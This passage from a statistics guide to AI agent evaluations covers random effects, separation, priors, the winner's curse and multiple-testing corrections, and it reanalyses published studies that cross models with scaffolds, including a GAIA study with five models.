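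Barr and colleagues made this argument for language experiments in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), and recommended random slopes for every effect under test, wherever the design allows them. In those experiments, people respond to a limited set of words or sentences, which play the same role as tasks do here.

A small study often has too little data to estimate that many terms. The full model has 14 numbers to estimate from the 32 success rates in the invented table: four averages, four standard deviations and six correlations between the u terms. Standard deviations are particularly hard to estimate. Even if the researcher knew the true contrast on each of eight tasks, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from about 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate. The software may fail to find a solution, or it may estimate that a slope's standard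 deviation is exactly zero. The zero estimate is more dangerous because the model then gives the same overly narrow interval as one without that slope, even though the data didn't show that the effect was constant.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this type to public leaderboards, with terms for tasks, models, scaffolds and each pair of these. Few agents had attempted a task twice in the same scaffold, so the researchers could not separate a three-way interaction on a particular task from the randomness of a single attempt. Likewise, a 2 × 2 study needs more than one run per cell to separate u₃ᵢ from this randomness.

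A common compromise is to drop the six correlations but keep the random slope for the effect under test. If that model still won't fit properly, the per-task contrasts are the better analysis. Their spread already includes any variation in the effect between tasks, so it needs no separate estimate.

### Cells with no successes or no failures

Log-odds cause a further problem on a file such as C, where the agent never succeeded without code. If p is the chance of success, the probability of ten failures in ten runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. This keeps rising as p approaches zero, where the log-odds go to minus infinity, so a logistic regression has no finite best estimate for that cell. The program eventually stops searching and prints a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error. The usual significance test can then miss the effect where it is most obvious. This problem, called separation, also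 occurs in a model for all the files if the agent fails every run in one of the four cells.

Firth's correction adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. In a model with a free estimate for every cell, it amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to each cell, so zero successes out of ten becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. A weak prior (a mild initial assumption that very large effects are unlikely) does much the same.

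The estimate is now finite, but its size depends heavily on the correction. For file C, these are the interactions in log-odds.

| Added to each count of successes and failures | Interaction on file C (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 (Firth's correction) | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 |

All three show a large, positive interaction, but the data can't support a more exact conclusion. The problem is much milder in percentage points, where Firth's correction changes the contrast on file C from 90 points to 82.

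### Partial pooling and the prior

The results from the other files can also help with an extreme one. A researcher could take each file's contrast at face value, or ignore the differences and give every file the average. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. In its simplest form, the estimate for file i is

m + k(dᵢ − m), where k = s² / (s² + v)

dᵢ is the contrast observed on the file and m is the average contrast. As before, s² measures true variation between files and v measures variation due to chance. If files truly differ a lot, k is near 1 and each file's estimate stays close to its observed contrast. If most of the variation is due to chance, the estimates move towards the average. With a typical chance standard deviation of 26 points, the estimate for file C would be 25 points if s were 10, 43 if s were 20, and 68 if s were 40.

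A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates s along with the other parameters. It starts with prior distributions, which describe the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update them. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. They argue that Miller's methods need 20 to 30 data points per group, that costly agent evaluations often have fewer, and that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with these smaller samples.

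With few tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. One example in *HiBayES* compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding and reasoning questions, using a prior that gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between the two areas is below 0.2 in log-odds. The model's success rates were 47% and 84%, which are 1.8 apart in log-odds. The prior did little harm because 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers outweighed it, but eight tasks would be too few to do so. A researcher who used this prior for the random slope of an interaction would almost rule out variation between tasks, and would be nearly as overconfident as if they had left the slope out.

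Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least an explicit assumption, open to criticism. They also recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to check whether it implies anything absurd. A more convincing answer is to show the result under several priors, as the next table does for the average interaction in the invented study. Each prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and for simplicity the calculation treats the standard error of 13.1 as known.

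| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the interaction is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.5 | −10 to 21 | 76% |
| 30 points | 12.6 | −11 to 36 | 85% |
| 100 points | 14.7 | −11 to 40 | 87% |

The estimated interaction nearly triples from the first row to the last, so any report of its size needs to state the prior. The researcher can safely report that the sign is uncertain under all three priors.

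Some comparisons depend completely on the prior. Hardy and colleagues point out that a prior can produce an estimate where the data contain little information, but it can't supply the missing evidence. If the researcher never ran the cell with both the hint and code, the statistical model would still estimate an interaction, based entirely on its assumptions.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, on an agent benchmark, estimates of the effect of reasoning from a hierarchical Bayesian model were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can make even wrong estimates stable.

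*HiBayES* treats two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is unsafe for small studies, because with few tasks an interval can be so wide that it contains almost any other. To show that an interaction is negligible, the researcher should decide beforehand how large an interaction would matter, say 10 points, and check that the whole interval lies between −10 and 10. The interval from −16 to 46 is far too wide to meet that standard.

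### Choosing a method

For a balanced study with six to about 20 tasks, the best default is per-task contrasts with a t interval and a sign-flip test. Readers can check these by hand and easily spot a single unusual task. A statistical model is worth adding when runs are missing or the researcher needs results in log-odds. If the model's interval is much narrower than the t interval, the likely reason is a missing random slope or a strong prior.

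| Method | Main assumptions | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task contrasts with a t interval | Tasks are independent, and contrasts roughly follow a bell curve | One task dominates, or there are only three or four tasks |
| Sign-flip test | With no effect, each contrast is equally likely to be positive or negative | With fewer than six tasks, p cannot fall below 0.05 |
| Cluster bootstrap | The tasks in the study show the full variety of tasks | Intervals are too narrow with few tasks |
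| Cluster-robust errors | Tasks are independent, and there are many of them | Errors are too small with few tasks, and CR2 only partly fixes this |
| Wild bootstrap | Deviations are symmetric when there is no effect | With few tasks, there are few distinct sign patterns |
| Logistic model with task intercepts only | Each factor has the same effect in log-odds on every task | Intervals are too narrow if effects differ between tasks |
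| Logistic model with random slopes | Differences between tasks follow bell curves in log-odds | With few tasks, it may not fit or may set a slope's variation to zero |
| Firth's correction | Extremely large effects are unlikely | It gives a finite estimate, but the size depends on the correction |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | As for the model with random slopes, plus a prior for every term | With few tasks, the prior can decide the result |

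## Picking the best cell and testing many effects

A factorial study shows each factor's average effect and which combination scored highest, and choosing by average effect can give a different agent than choosing by score. In the Lean study, all three tools had positive main effects, so choosing by average effect would give the full agent, which scored 60.5%. The agent with feedback and search but no translator scored 62.0%, the highest of the eight combinations.

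*Learning from Research* (2026), which builds agents by combining separately developed modules, reports a similar case. Replacing a skills module that scored 75.4% on its own with one that scored 73.7% raised the combination's score from 80.7% to 84.8%. These scores come from 57 tasks with three runs each, so the two modules differed by three successes out of 171 and the two combinations by seven. Both differences could be due to chance, but a module's score on its own needn't predict how well it works with others.

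Someone assessing how dangerous an agent could be has good reason to look at the best combination. An attacker can try several scaffolds and keep the one that works, so an average that includes the weak ones understates the threat. But the highest score in a study usually overestimates how well that combination performs.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Each cell's score is its true success rate plus some luck, so choosing the highest score favours lucky cells. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that are all equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors. The last column here applies those figures to cells with a standard error of 7 points.

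| Equally good cells | Overstatement of the best, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.8 |

If all eight cells of a study have a true success rate of 50%, the best-scoring cell will reach about 60% by chance. This inflation is routine in automated searches. *HarnessFlow* (2026) tries up to 15 candidate harnesses, and the best-scoring of 15 equally good harnesses would land about 1.7 standard errors above its true performance.

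On average, the winning cell's observed score doesn't understate its true score. Its observed score is at least as high as the truly best cell's, and its true score is no higher, so its error (observed minus true score) is at least as large as the truly best cell's error, which averages zero. The overstatement is small when one cell is much better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides which cell wins.

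The gap between the best and worst cells has the same problem. If three scaffolds are equally good, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true success rate and the lowest is 0.85 below it, so the gap averages 1.7 standard errors. On 100 tasks with one run each and a success rate of 50%, that is 8.5 percentage points. Some studies report this gap as a measure of how much the scaffold matters. Averaging it over many models doesn't cancel the noise, because the gap is never negative.

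Both figures shrink when every cell runs the same tasks. In the earlier example of 12 files with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a cell with five repeats had a standard error of 10.6 points. If eight cells had independent errors of that size, the best would look 15 points too good. When the cells share the same files, an easy set raises all eight scores together and doesn't affect which cell wins. Only the noise between runs affects that, and its standard error was 4.9 points, so the overstatement falls to 7 points. The gap between three scaffolds falls from 18 points to about 8. These smaller figures assume that the settings have the same effect on every file. If they don't, a cell can also win because its settings happen to suit these 12.

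### Choosing on some tasks and measuring on others

The simplest remedy is to choose the best cell on a set of development tasks and then measure it on fresh ones, so the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes only the luck in individual runs, because settings that happen to suit those tasks will still suit them.

Ho and colleagues divided their 46 simulator tasks this way. They used 18 to develop the memory sheet and similar guidance, used 17 to compare combinations of components, held back ten for the final evaluation, and dropped one. The extra combination they ran, S, X and M, was the one the main effects predicted would be best. It scored slightly below its prediction, as the optimizer's curse would lead you to expect, but the shortfall was within the noise.

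That extra run was worthwhile, because splitting the tasks doesn't protect a prediction from a faulty formula. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a fitted model is accurate on average but badly wrong where data are scarce. The search for the best treatment picks one from that region, and none of the predicted benefit is real, even though the example uses different data to choose the treatment and to evaluate it. A researcher who picks a winner from the half of the cells that a fractional design left out runs a similar risk, and should measure that cell before reporting its score.

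A score on fresh tasks estimates the winning cell's true success rate, which may be lower than the best cell's. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates three quantities that people conflate under the name "winner's curse". Suppose the best of eight cells has a true success rate of 64%, but a cell with a true rate of 60% wins with an observed 70%. The observed score is 10 points above the winner's true rate and 6 points above the best cell's, and choosing the wrong cell accounts for the 4-point difference. Fresh tasks would put the winner at about 60%. A company about to deploy this agent needs that number, but an assessor who treats it as the limit of what the model can do will be 4 points too low. Testing the top two or three cells on the fresh tasks reduces this risk, as long as the report gives all their scores.

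With only 12 files, a split leaves too few tasks either to pick the best cell or to estimate its score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that works on the original data. It gives a valid interval for the winner even when candidates are dependent, as they are when they share tasks. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each score towards a prior estimate, much as partial pooling does. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior.

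### A study of all 32 subsets

Liu's study of five agent components illustrates the effect of picking the best cell well, because Liu repeated some of the cells. Each component (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning or reflection) is a short block of text in the agent's instructions. The tool block lets the agent search, look up a keyword and submit an answer. The reflection block has the agent ask itself after each step whether it is getting closer to the answer. The agent has four steps per question.

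The two benchmarks are HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HotpotQA is scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Liu used 100 questions from each benchmark and ran all 32 subsets on both with Llama-3.1-8B. Liu also ran all 32 on HotpotQA with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and ran a selection of subsets with two small Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

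In the first sweep of HotpotQA with the 8B model, the agent with tools alone scored highest. Liu then repeated the more interesting subsets with ten random seeds, one of which was the seed from the first sweep.

| Components | First sweep | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
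| Tools, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Tools, planning, memory, reasoning | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| Tools, planning | 0.204 | 0.222 |
| Tools, memory, reflection | 0.204 | 0.193 |
| Tools, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning | 0.147 | 0.181 |

The top three subsets all fell by at least 0.05, and the bottom two rose. The third-place subset dropped to last, and tools with memory rose from tenth to second. Selection explains only part of the winner's fall, because the 11 subsets together averaged 0.016 less over ten seeds than in the first sweep, which was slightly lucky for nearly all of them. This also helps explain why the full agent, which nobody had picked for its score, fell from 0.210 to 0.177. Tools alone still led the full agent, but by 0.056 instead of 0.074.

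Liu's main finding is that in all six settings tested, some smaller subset matched or beat the full agent. But this compares the highest of many scores with a single score. If all 32 subsets were equally good, the full agent would rank first only one time in 32. With the 70B model, the best subset scored 0.441 and the full agent 0.372, a difference that Liu acknowledges isn't significant (p = 0.13). In that sweep, the scores of the 16 subsets with tools had a standard deviation of 0.028. On the 8B model, a single subset's score varied by between 0.027 and 0.049 from seed to seed. If the 70B model is about as noisy, chance could account for all the differences between the 16.

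The biggest difference was on GSM8K, where tools, reasoning and reflection together scored 43% and the full agent scored 24% (p = 0.010). That p-value isn't corrected for picking the best of 31 subsets. Multiplying it by 31, the most cautious correction, gives 0.31. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the subsets tested on HotpotQA all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The evidence that extra components hurt therefore comes mainly from the 8B model on HotpotQA, the only setting with repeated seeds.

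### Shapley values

Liu also uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to divide the full agent's gain among the five components. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the components one by one.

Two components can be added in only two orders, and a component's Shapley value averages its contribution over both. In the invented shop table, code adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after the hint, so its Shapley value is 35. The hint adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after code, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 60 points, the whole gain from 20% to 80%. With two components, the Shapley values equal the main effects.

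With three or more components, they differ slightly from the main effects because they give more weight to gains over the bare agent and the nearly complete agent. The three components in the Lean study can be added in six orders. Search comes first in two of them (+13.25 points each), last in two (+1.75 each), right after the translator in one (+11.50) and right after feedback in one (+0.75). Its average gain is 7.0 points, compared with a main effect of 6.8. The same calculation gives 32.5 for feedback and 1.2 for the translator, and the three values sum to the full agent's gain of 40.75. This division doesn't depend on the order in which components are added, whereas a chart of cumulative gains does.

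| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These are Liu's values for the 8B model. Tool use has the largest value in both columns, partly because the tool block also contains the command for submitting an answer, as Liu points out. Agents without tools therefore also lacked the normal way to finish.

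A Shapley value is an average, so it doesn't show which components to install. Structured reasoning has a positive Shapley value on HotpotQA, but adding it to tools lowered the score in the first sweep and made no clear difference over ten seeds.

### Are the effects additive?

Liu claims that the components' effects are mainly additive, so a developer can assess each one separately, but also that a component's effect can change sign depending on what else is present. These claims are hard to reconcile because an additive effect stays the same whatever other components are present.

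The evidence for additivity is the earlier comparison between a formula with only main effects and one that adds all ten pairwise interactions. When Liu left out one cell at a time and predicted it from the other 31, the main-effects formula explained 0.872 of the variance and the pairwise formula explained 0.748.

But the pairwise formula has 16 numbers to estimate from 32 noisy averages. In a balanced design like this one, leaving a cell out multiplies its prediction error by 1/(1 − k/32), where k is the number of estimates. For the pairwise formula (k = 16), every error doubles, and the unexplained variance rises from 6.3% to 25.2%. For the main-effects formula (k = 6), errors grow by 23%, and the unexplained variance rises from 8.4% to about 12.7%. To predict left-out cells better than main effects alone, the pairwise terms would have had to remove more than 60% of the variation that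 main effects left over. They removed a quarter, and ten useless terms would remove more than that on average.

So the sweep contains no sign of pairwise interactions, but it could easily have missed them. The largest estimate, between reasoning and reflection, is +0.031. Judging by the scatter around the pairwise formula, its 95% margin is roughly ±0.046, so the true value could be from about −0.015 to +0.077. For comparison, the whole difference between tools alone and the full agent is 0.056 over ten seeds.

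The evidence for sign reversals is no better. Liu's main example is structured reasoning, which lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone but raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. The higher score in the second comparison is the 0.254 that fell to 0.170 over ten seeds, and the drop in the first comparison shrank to 0.018. Liu drew the example from 325 comparisons of a component's gain when added to a smaller and a larger set of components. None of the 20 most extreme was significant after correction. The gain was greater in the larger set in 56% of the comparisons. Noise alone would produce about 50% if effects were perfectly additive, and Liu accepts that 56% isn't distinguishable from that.

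The largest interaction of all, a three-way one between tools, reasoning and reflection, was +0.175, and Liu labels it exploratory until more seeds confirm it. The four subsets with tools contribute 0.126 of that figure, and the paper's own ten-seed averages allow a check on them:

first sweep: 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126

ten seeds: 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045

Nearly two thirds of this part disappears, and the remainder has a margin of about ±0.05. It is reasonable to assume additivity when predicting these scores, but the data are not enough to establish it or to identify a convincing exception.

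### Testing many effects

A 2 × 2 study tests three effects, and a study with three factors tests seven. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*, point out that if none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 14% with two factors (1 − 0.95³), about 30% with three and 54% with four. By the same formula, a five-component study like Liu's would have an 80% chance. Cramer and colleagues checked every 2010 article in six psychology journals. Almost half used multiway ANOVA, and only about 1% of those corrected for multiple tests.

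Two corrections are common. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It starts from the largest p-value and compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/k. Once a p-value passes, it and all the smaller ones are significant.

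Liu compared tools alone with ten larger subsets over the ten seeds. These are the seven smallest p-values.

| Added to tools | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Planning, reasoning | 0.001 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Reflection | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Memory, reflection | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Planning, memory, reasoning | 0.016 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
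| All four | 0.023 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Reasoning | 0.364 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Holm's procedure stops at the third row, leaving two significant results, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps six. Liu reports that four results remain significant after Holm's correction, but for a family of six tests instead of ten. The number of significant results depends on which tests are included in the family, and it is easy to choose a convenient family after seeing the results.

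To pre-register a study, the researcher writes down a few contrasts, the scale and the method of analysis before the first run, and treats everything else as exploratory. Cramer and colleagues note that a single hypothesis fixed beforehand needs no correction, however many other effects the design could test. If the comparison of tools alone with the full agent had been that hypothesis, p = 0.023 would be fairly good evidence. But tools alone became the obvious candidate by winning the first sweep, which is one of the ten seeds in the comparison. Without that seed, p rises to 0.046.

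Registering fewer contrasts also narrows the margins. In the 480-run plan, the guidance × tools interaction has a margin of ±24 points if it is the only registered contrast. Dividing the 5% equally widens the margin to ±28 points with two contrasts and to about ±36 with all seven effects.

Even when several effects remain significant after correction, their order may be unknown. *YouRA* (2026) removed each of four components from an agent that carries out research projects, using three models and ten tasks. All four removals lowered the score significantly after Holm's correction. When the researchers compared the four losses with one another, every adjusted p-value was 1.000, so they declined to rank the components. They also treated the 30 combinations of model and task as independent observations. Different models' results on the same task are probably related, so the evidence for the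 four losses may be somewhat weaker than it looks.

### Dropping interactions that aren't significant

Researchers often test the interaction, drop it from the regression if it isn't significant, and read the remaining coefficients as the effect of each factor. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals. Nineteen used the "short" model, which leaves out the interactions. This model has more statistical power if the interactions are zero, but it gives wrong answers if they aren't.

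The eight-file study from the previous section shows how this goes wrong. Its interaction was +15 points with an interval from −16 to 46, so a researcher following this habit would drop it and report that code execution adds 28.75 points. That is a correct estimate of the main effect, which in a balanced study is the same whether or not the interaction stays in the regression. But the main effect is an average over agents with and without the hint, and it shouldn't be read as the effect for an agent without it. For that agent, code execution added 21.25 points, with an interval from 14 to 28, which just excludes the reported figure.

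Muralidharan and colleagues, like Gelman, warn that interaction estimates are likely to be much too large when only the significant ones are kept. It is better to report every planned interaction with its interval, and the simple effects alongside the main effects.

If a researcher only wants to know what each setting does on its own, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the combined cell empty. With 240 runs, this raises the number per cell from 60 to 80, because the runs are split among three cells (the bare agent, code alone and the hint alone) instead of four. The advice suits a policy experiment in which the combined treatment was never an option. But an agent's users will often have both the tool and the guidance, and those users most need the results from the combined cell.

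### Showing that an interaction is negligible

A non-significant interaction may be close to zero, or the study may be too small to measure it. The Lean study has an example of each. The interaction between search and the translator is −0.4 points, with an interval from −6.9 to 6.1, and the interaction between feedback and the translator is −5.9 points, with an interval from −12.4 to 0.6.

The previous section's rule distinguishes them, because it counts an interaction as negligible only if the whole interval lies within a margin fixed beforehand, which statisticians call an equivalence margin. With a margin of 10 points in either direction, the interaction between search and the translator is negligible, while the one between feedback and the translator is unresolved. An interaction can also be both statistically significant and negligible, for example if its interval runs from 2 to 8 points.

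The margin should be based on the decision the study will inform. If a tool is worth using only when it adds at least 15 points, and it adds 30 without guidance, an interaction of −10 wouldn't change the decision but one of −20 would. The researcher also has to state whether the margin is in percentage points or log-odds.

Equivalence tests normally use a 90% interval because they amount to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. They still need a lot of data. If the true interaction is zero and the assumptions of the 480-run plan hold, a study would need about 120 files, ten times as many as planned, to have an 80% chance of showing that the interaction is within 10 points of zero. With a margin of 20 points, about 30 files would be enough.

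## Published studies that cross model and scaffold

If better models depend less on their scaffolds, studies that cross model and scaffold should find an interaction, with smaller scaffold effects for stronger models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit this prediction well, since a different harness raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points even at maximum reasoning effort. But one model can't show a trend, so studies that run several models through the same scaffolds give better evidence.

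### Five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, crossed five models with three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that may require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and run code. Starace used the 53 questions at Level 1 and the 86 harder ones at Level 2. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error.

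The baseline scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between planning and acting. In the second scaffold, the same model played three roles: a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that accepted the answer or sent it back. In the third, the model first wrote a plan without access to tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

Three of the models are Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from weakest to strongest. The other two are Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are the success rates at Level 2.

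| Model | ReAct | Three-role | Two-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A software fault ended 314 runs across the two levels, all of them with Anthropic models in the three-role and two-phase scaffolds. The main figures count these runs as failures, and the figures in brackets leave them out.

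Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data. The first was that the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1. This held, as Haiku's gap there was 23 points. The second was that the frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps than the other two. Starace concludes that this failed, because the largest gap in the study was Opus's at Level 2, which was 28 points without the faulty runs and 14 with them. The scaffold × model interaction was highly significant with or without those runs.

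The third prediction was that the three-role scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, the scaffold clearly beat ReAct with Haiku and Opus but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. The fourth prediction was that the two-phase scaffold would do best on questions with attached documents. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this, and that support disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. The test was weak, though, because only 16 questions had such attachments, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all ten of those at Level 2 correctly with ReAct.

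### Did the second prediction fail?

The second prediction compared two groups of models. Averaging Starace's gaps within each group gives these results, in percentage points.

| | Frontier models | Haiku and Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, faults counted as failures | 7 | 15 |
| Level 1, faulty runs left out | 4 | 19 |
| Level 2, faults counted as failures | 12 | 15 |
| Level 2, faulty runs left out | 17 | 24 |

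The frontier models have the smaller average gap in every row, as predicted. This is weak support because the other group has only two models.

Starace reaches the opposite conclusion partly from the regression coefficients, which compare how much each model gains from leaving ReAct with how much Opus gains. Most of the coefficients are negative once the faulty runs are excluded, but a model that gains less from a scaffold doesn't necessarily depend less on it. Haiku has the most negative coefficient because the two-phase scaffold lowers its score, so Haiku is very sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

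Chance also inflates any gap between the best and worst scaffolds. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 is 5.8 points, but judging by the intervals for its pairwise differences, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points on average. Intervals for such gaps nearly always exclude zero. Starace treats this case as borderline because the gap's interval, from 1.9 to 13.2, excludes zero, but the interval for the ordinary difference between the same two scaffolds, from −1.6 to 13.2, includes it.

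### A baseline with different tools

The plan was to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but the ReAct runs used an existing implementation with its own set. It had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it didn't have their text editor. Starace acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in both the loop and the tools.

This affects the headline result, because Opus's 28-point gain is the difference between ReAct and the three-role scaffold. The search tool also differed between models, since it used each provider's own search service where one was available. Opus may have gained so much because Anthropic's search works better for it than the browser did. Starace suggests that model family determines whether the three-role scaffold helps, but model family also determines the search service, so the study can't separate their effects.

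The cleanest comparison is between the three-role and two-phase scaffolds, which share a search tool, a command line, a Python interpreter and a text editor. Each entry below is the three-role score minus the two-phase score in points, with a 95% interval and faulty runs excluded.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +25.0 (15.1 to 35.1) | +26.2 (16.8 to 35.8) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 (−7.8 to 6.4) | +3.5 (−4.3 to 11.6) |
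| Opus 4.7 | −2.9 (−7.9 to 1.7) | +1.3 (−3.5 to 6.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 (−10.7 to 7.5) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 (−6.3 to 5.7) | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Opus now looks like one of the least sensitive models. Haiku is by far the most sensitive at both levels, and its differences fall only to 23 and 20 points when the faults count as failures.

There is also a crossover at Level 2, where Haiku does better with three roles and Gemini with two phases. Gemini's result deserves a replication, because it only just passes Holm's correction for the ten comparisons in the table and no registered prediction was about this pair of scaffolds as a whole. The difference between Haiku and Gemini is much better supported, at 31 points (roughly ±11) even with the faults counted as failures.

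With the tools held equal, the weakest model, Haiku, depended most on its scaffold, but among the other four, better models did not consistently depend less on it. A study with several weak models could show whether Haiku is typical.

Haiku's problem with the two-phase scaffold may also have a mundane cause, answer formatting. GAIA's scoring program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, so a correct answer in the wrong format can fail. The three-role prompts forbid headings, formatting and explanations, and the rater checks the format. The two-phase prompt only asks for the bare value, with no later check. If Haiku often wrapped correct answers in extra text, the prompts would explain much of the gap. Reading a few dozen of its failed runs would show whether it did.

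All five models ran without any reasoning settings, although the registered plan was to turn reasoning on. Starace treats reasoning as switched off for all five. But if some providers' models reason by default, the comparison between models also reflects which ones were reasoning.

### Runs lost to a software fault

The fault began when an agent asked Anthropic's service to fetch a web page whose address was no longer in the conversation. The service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognise, and the next request failed. ReAct had its own browser and never triggered the fault. At Level 2, Opus lost 43 of its 258 runs with the three-role scaffold and 53 with the two-phase one.

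Starace presents the results without these runs as the corrected ones, but the fault did not occur at random. The software loses addresses when it removes older material from a long conversation, and hard questions are more likely to produce long conversations. Leaving out the faulty runs may therefore remove hard questions from two scaffolds and keep them in the third, which would exaggerate Opus's 28 points.

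The three-role scaffold would score 69.8% if all 43 runs lost to the fault had failed, and 86.4% if all had succeeded. Its advantage over ReAct is therefore between 14 and 31 points. Opus gains at least 14 points on these questions however the lost runs would have turned out, but this gain is the combined effect of the scaffold and its tools.

At Level 1, the fault even changes the order of Opus's scaffolds. ReAct is the best, 13 points ahead of the two-phase scaffold, when faults count as failures, but the two are less than a point apart when the faulty runs are excluded.

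Scoring only the first attempts in the existing logs may give a better analysis. It would discard two thirds of the data but nearly eliminate the problem, because only five of the 314 faults happened on a first attempt, and none of those involved Opus.

### How strong is the interaction test?

The significance test probably overstated the evidence because its logistic model had a random intercept for each question but no random slopes. The test therefore treated the three attempts at a question in one cell as separate evidence about the interaction.

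In the worst case, all three attempts always give the same result, and the study has only a third of the information that the test assumed. Dividing the test statistic by three roughly corrects for this. With faults counted as failures, the statistic falls from 82.95 to 27.7, still well above the 15.5 needed for significance at the 5% level with eight degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises from almost zero to about 0.0005.

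The statistical model with the interaction term also failed its software's strict convergence check, which tests whether it found the best fit. This is a smaller concern, because a better fit would make the interaction more significant. There is therefore good statistical evidence that the three packages of scaffold and tools affect the models differently. But the test pools both levels and includes ReAct, so it can't show that the loop causes the difference or that stronger models gain more.

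### Cost and behaviour

Scaffolds can change how many tokens an agent uses much more than how often it succeeds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). On 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work, the scaffolds' pass rates differed by at most 8 points within a model. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

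These results don't establish that scaffolds have little effect on success on such tasks. On 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is four tasks, and the intervals for all but the largest difference include zero, so the study could easily miss a true difference of 5 points. The gap might also be larger under a token limit, because the scaffold that uses the most tokens would run out first.

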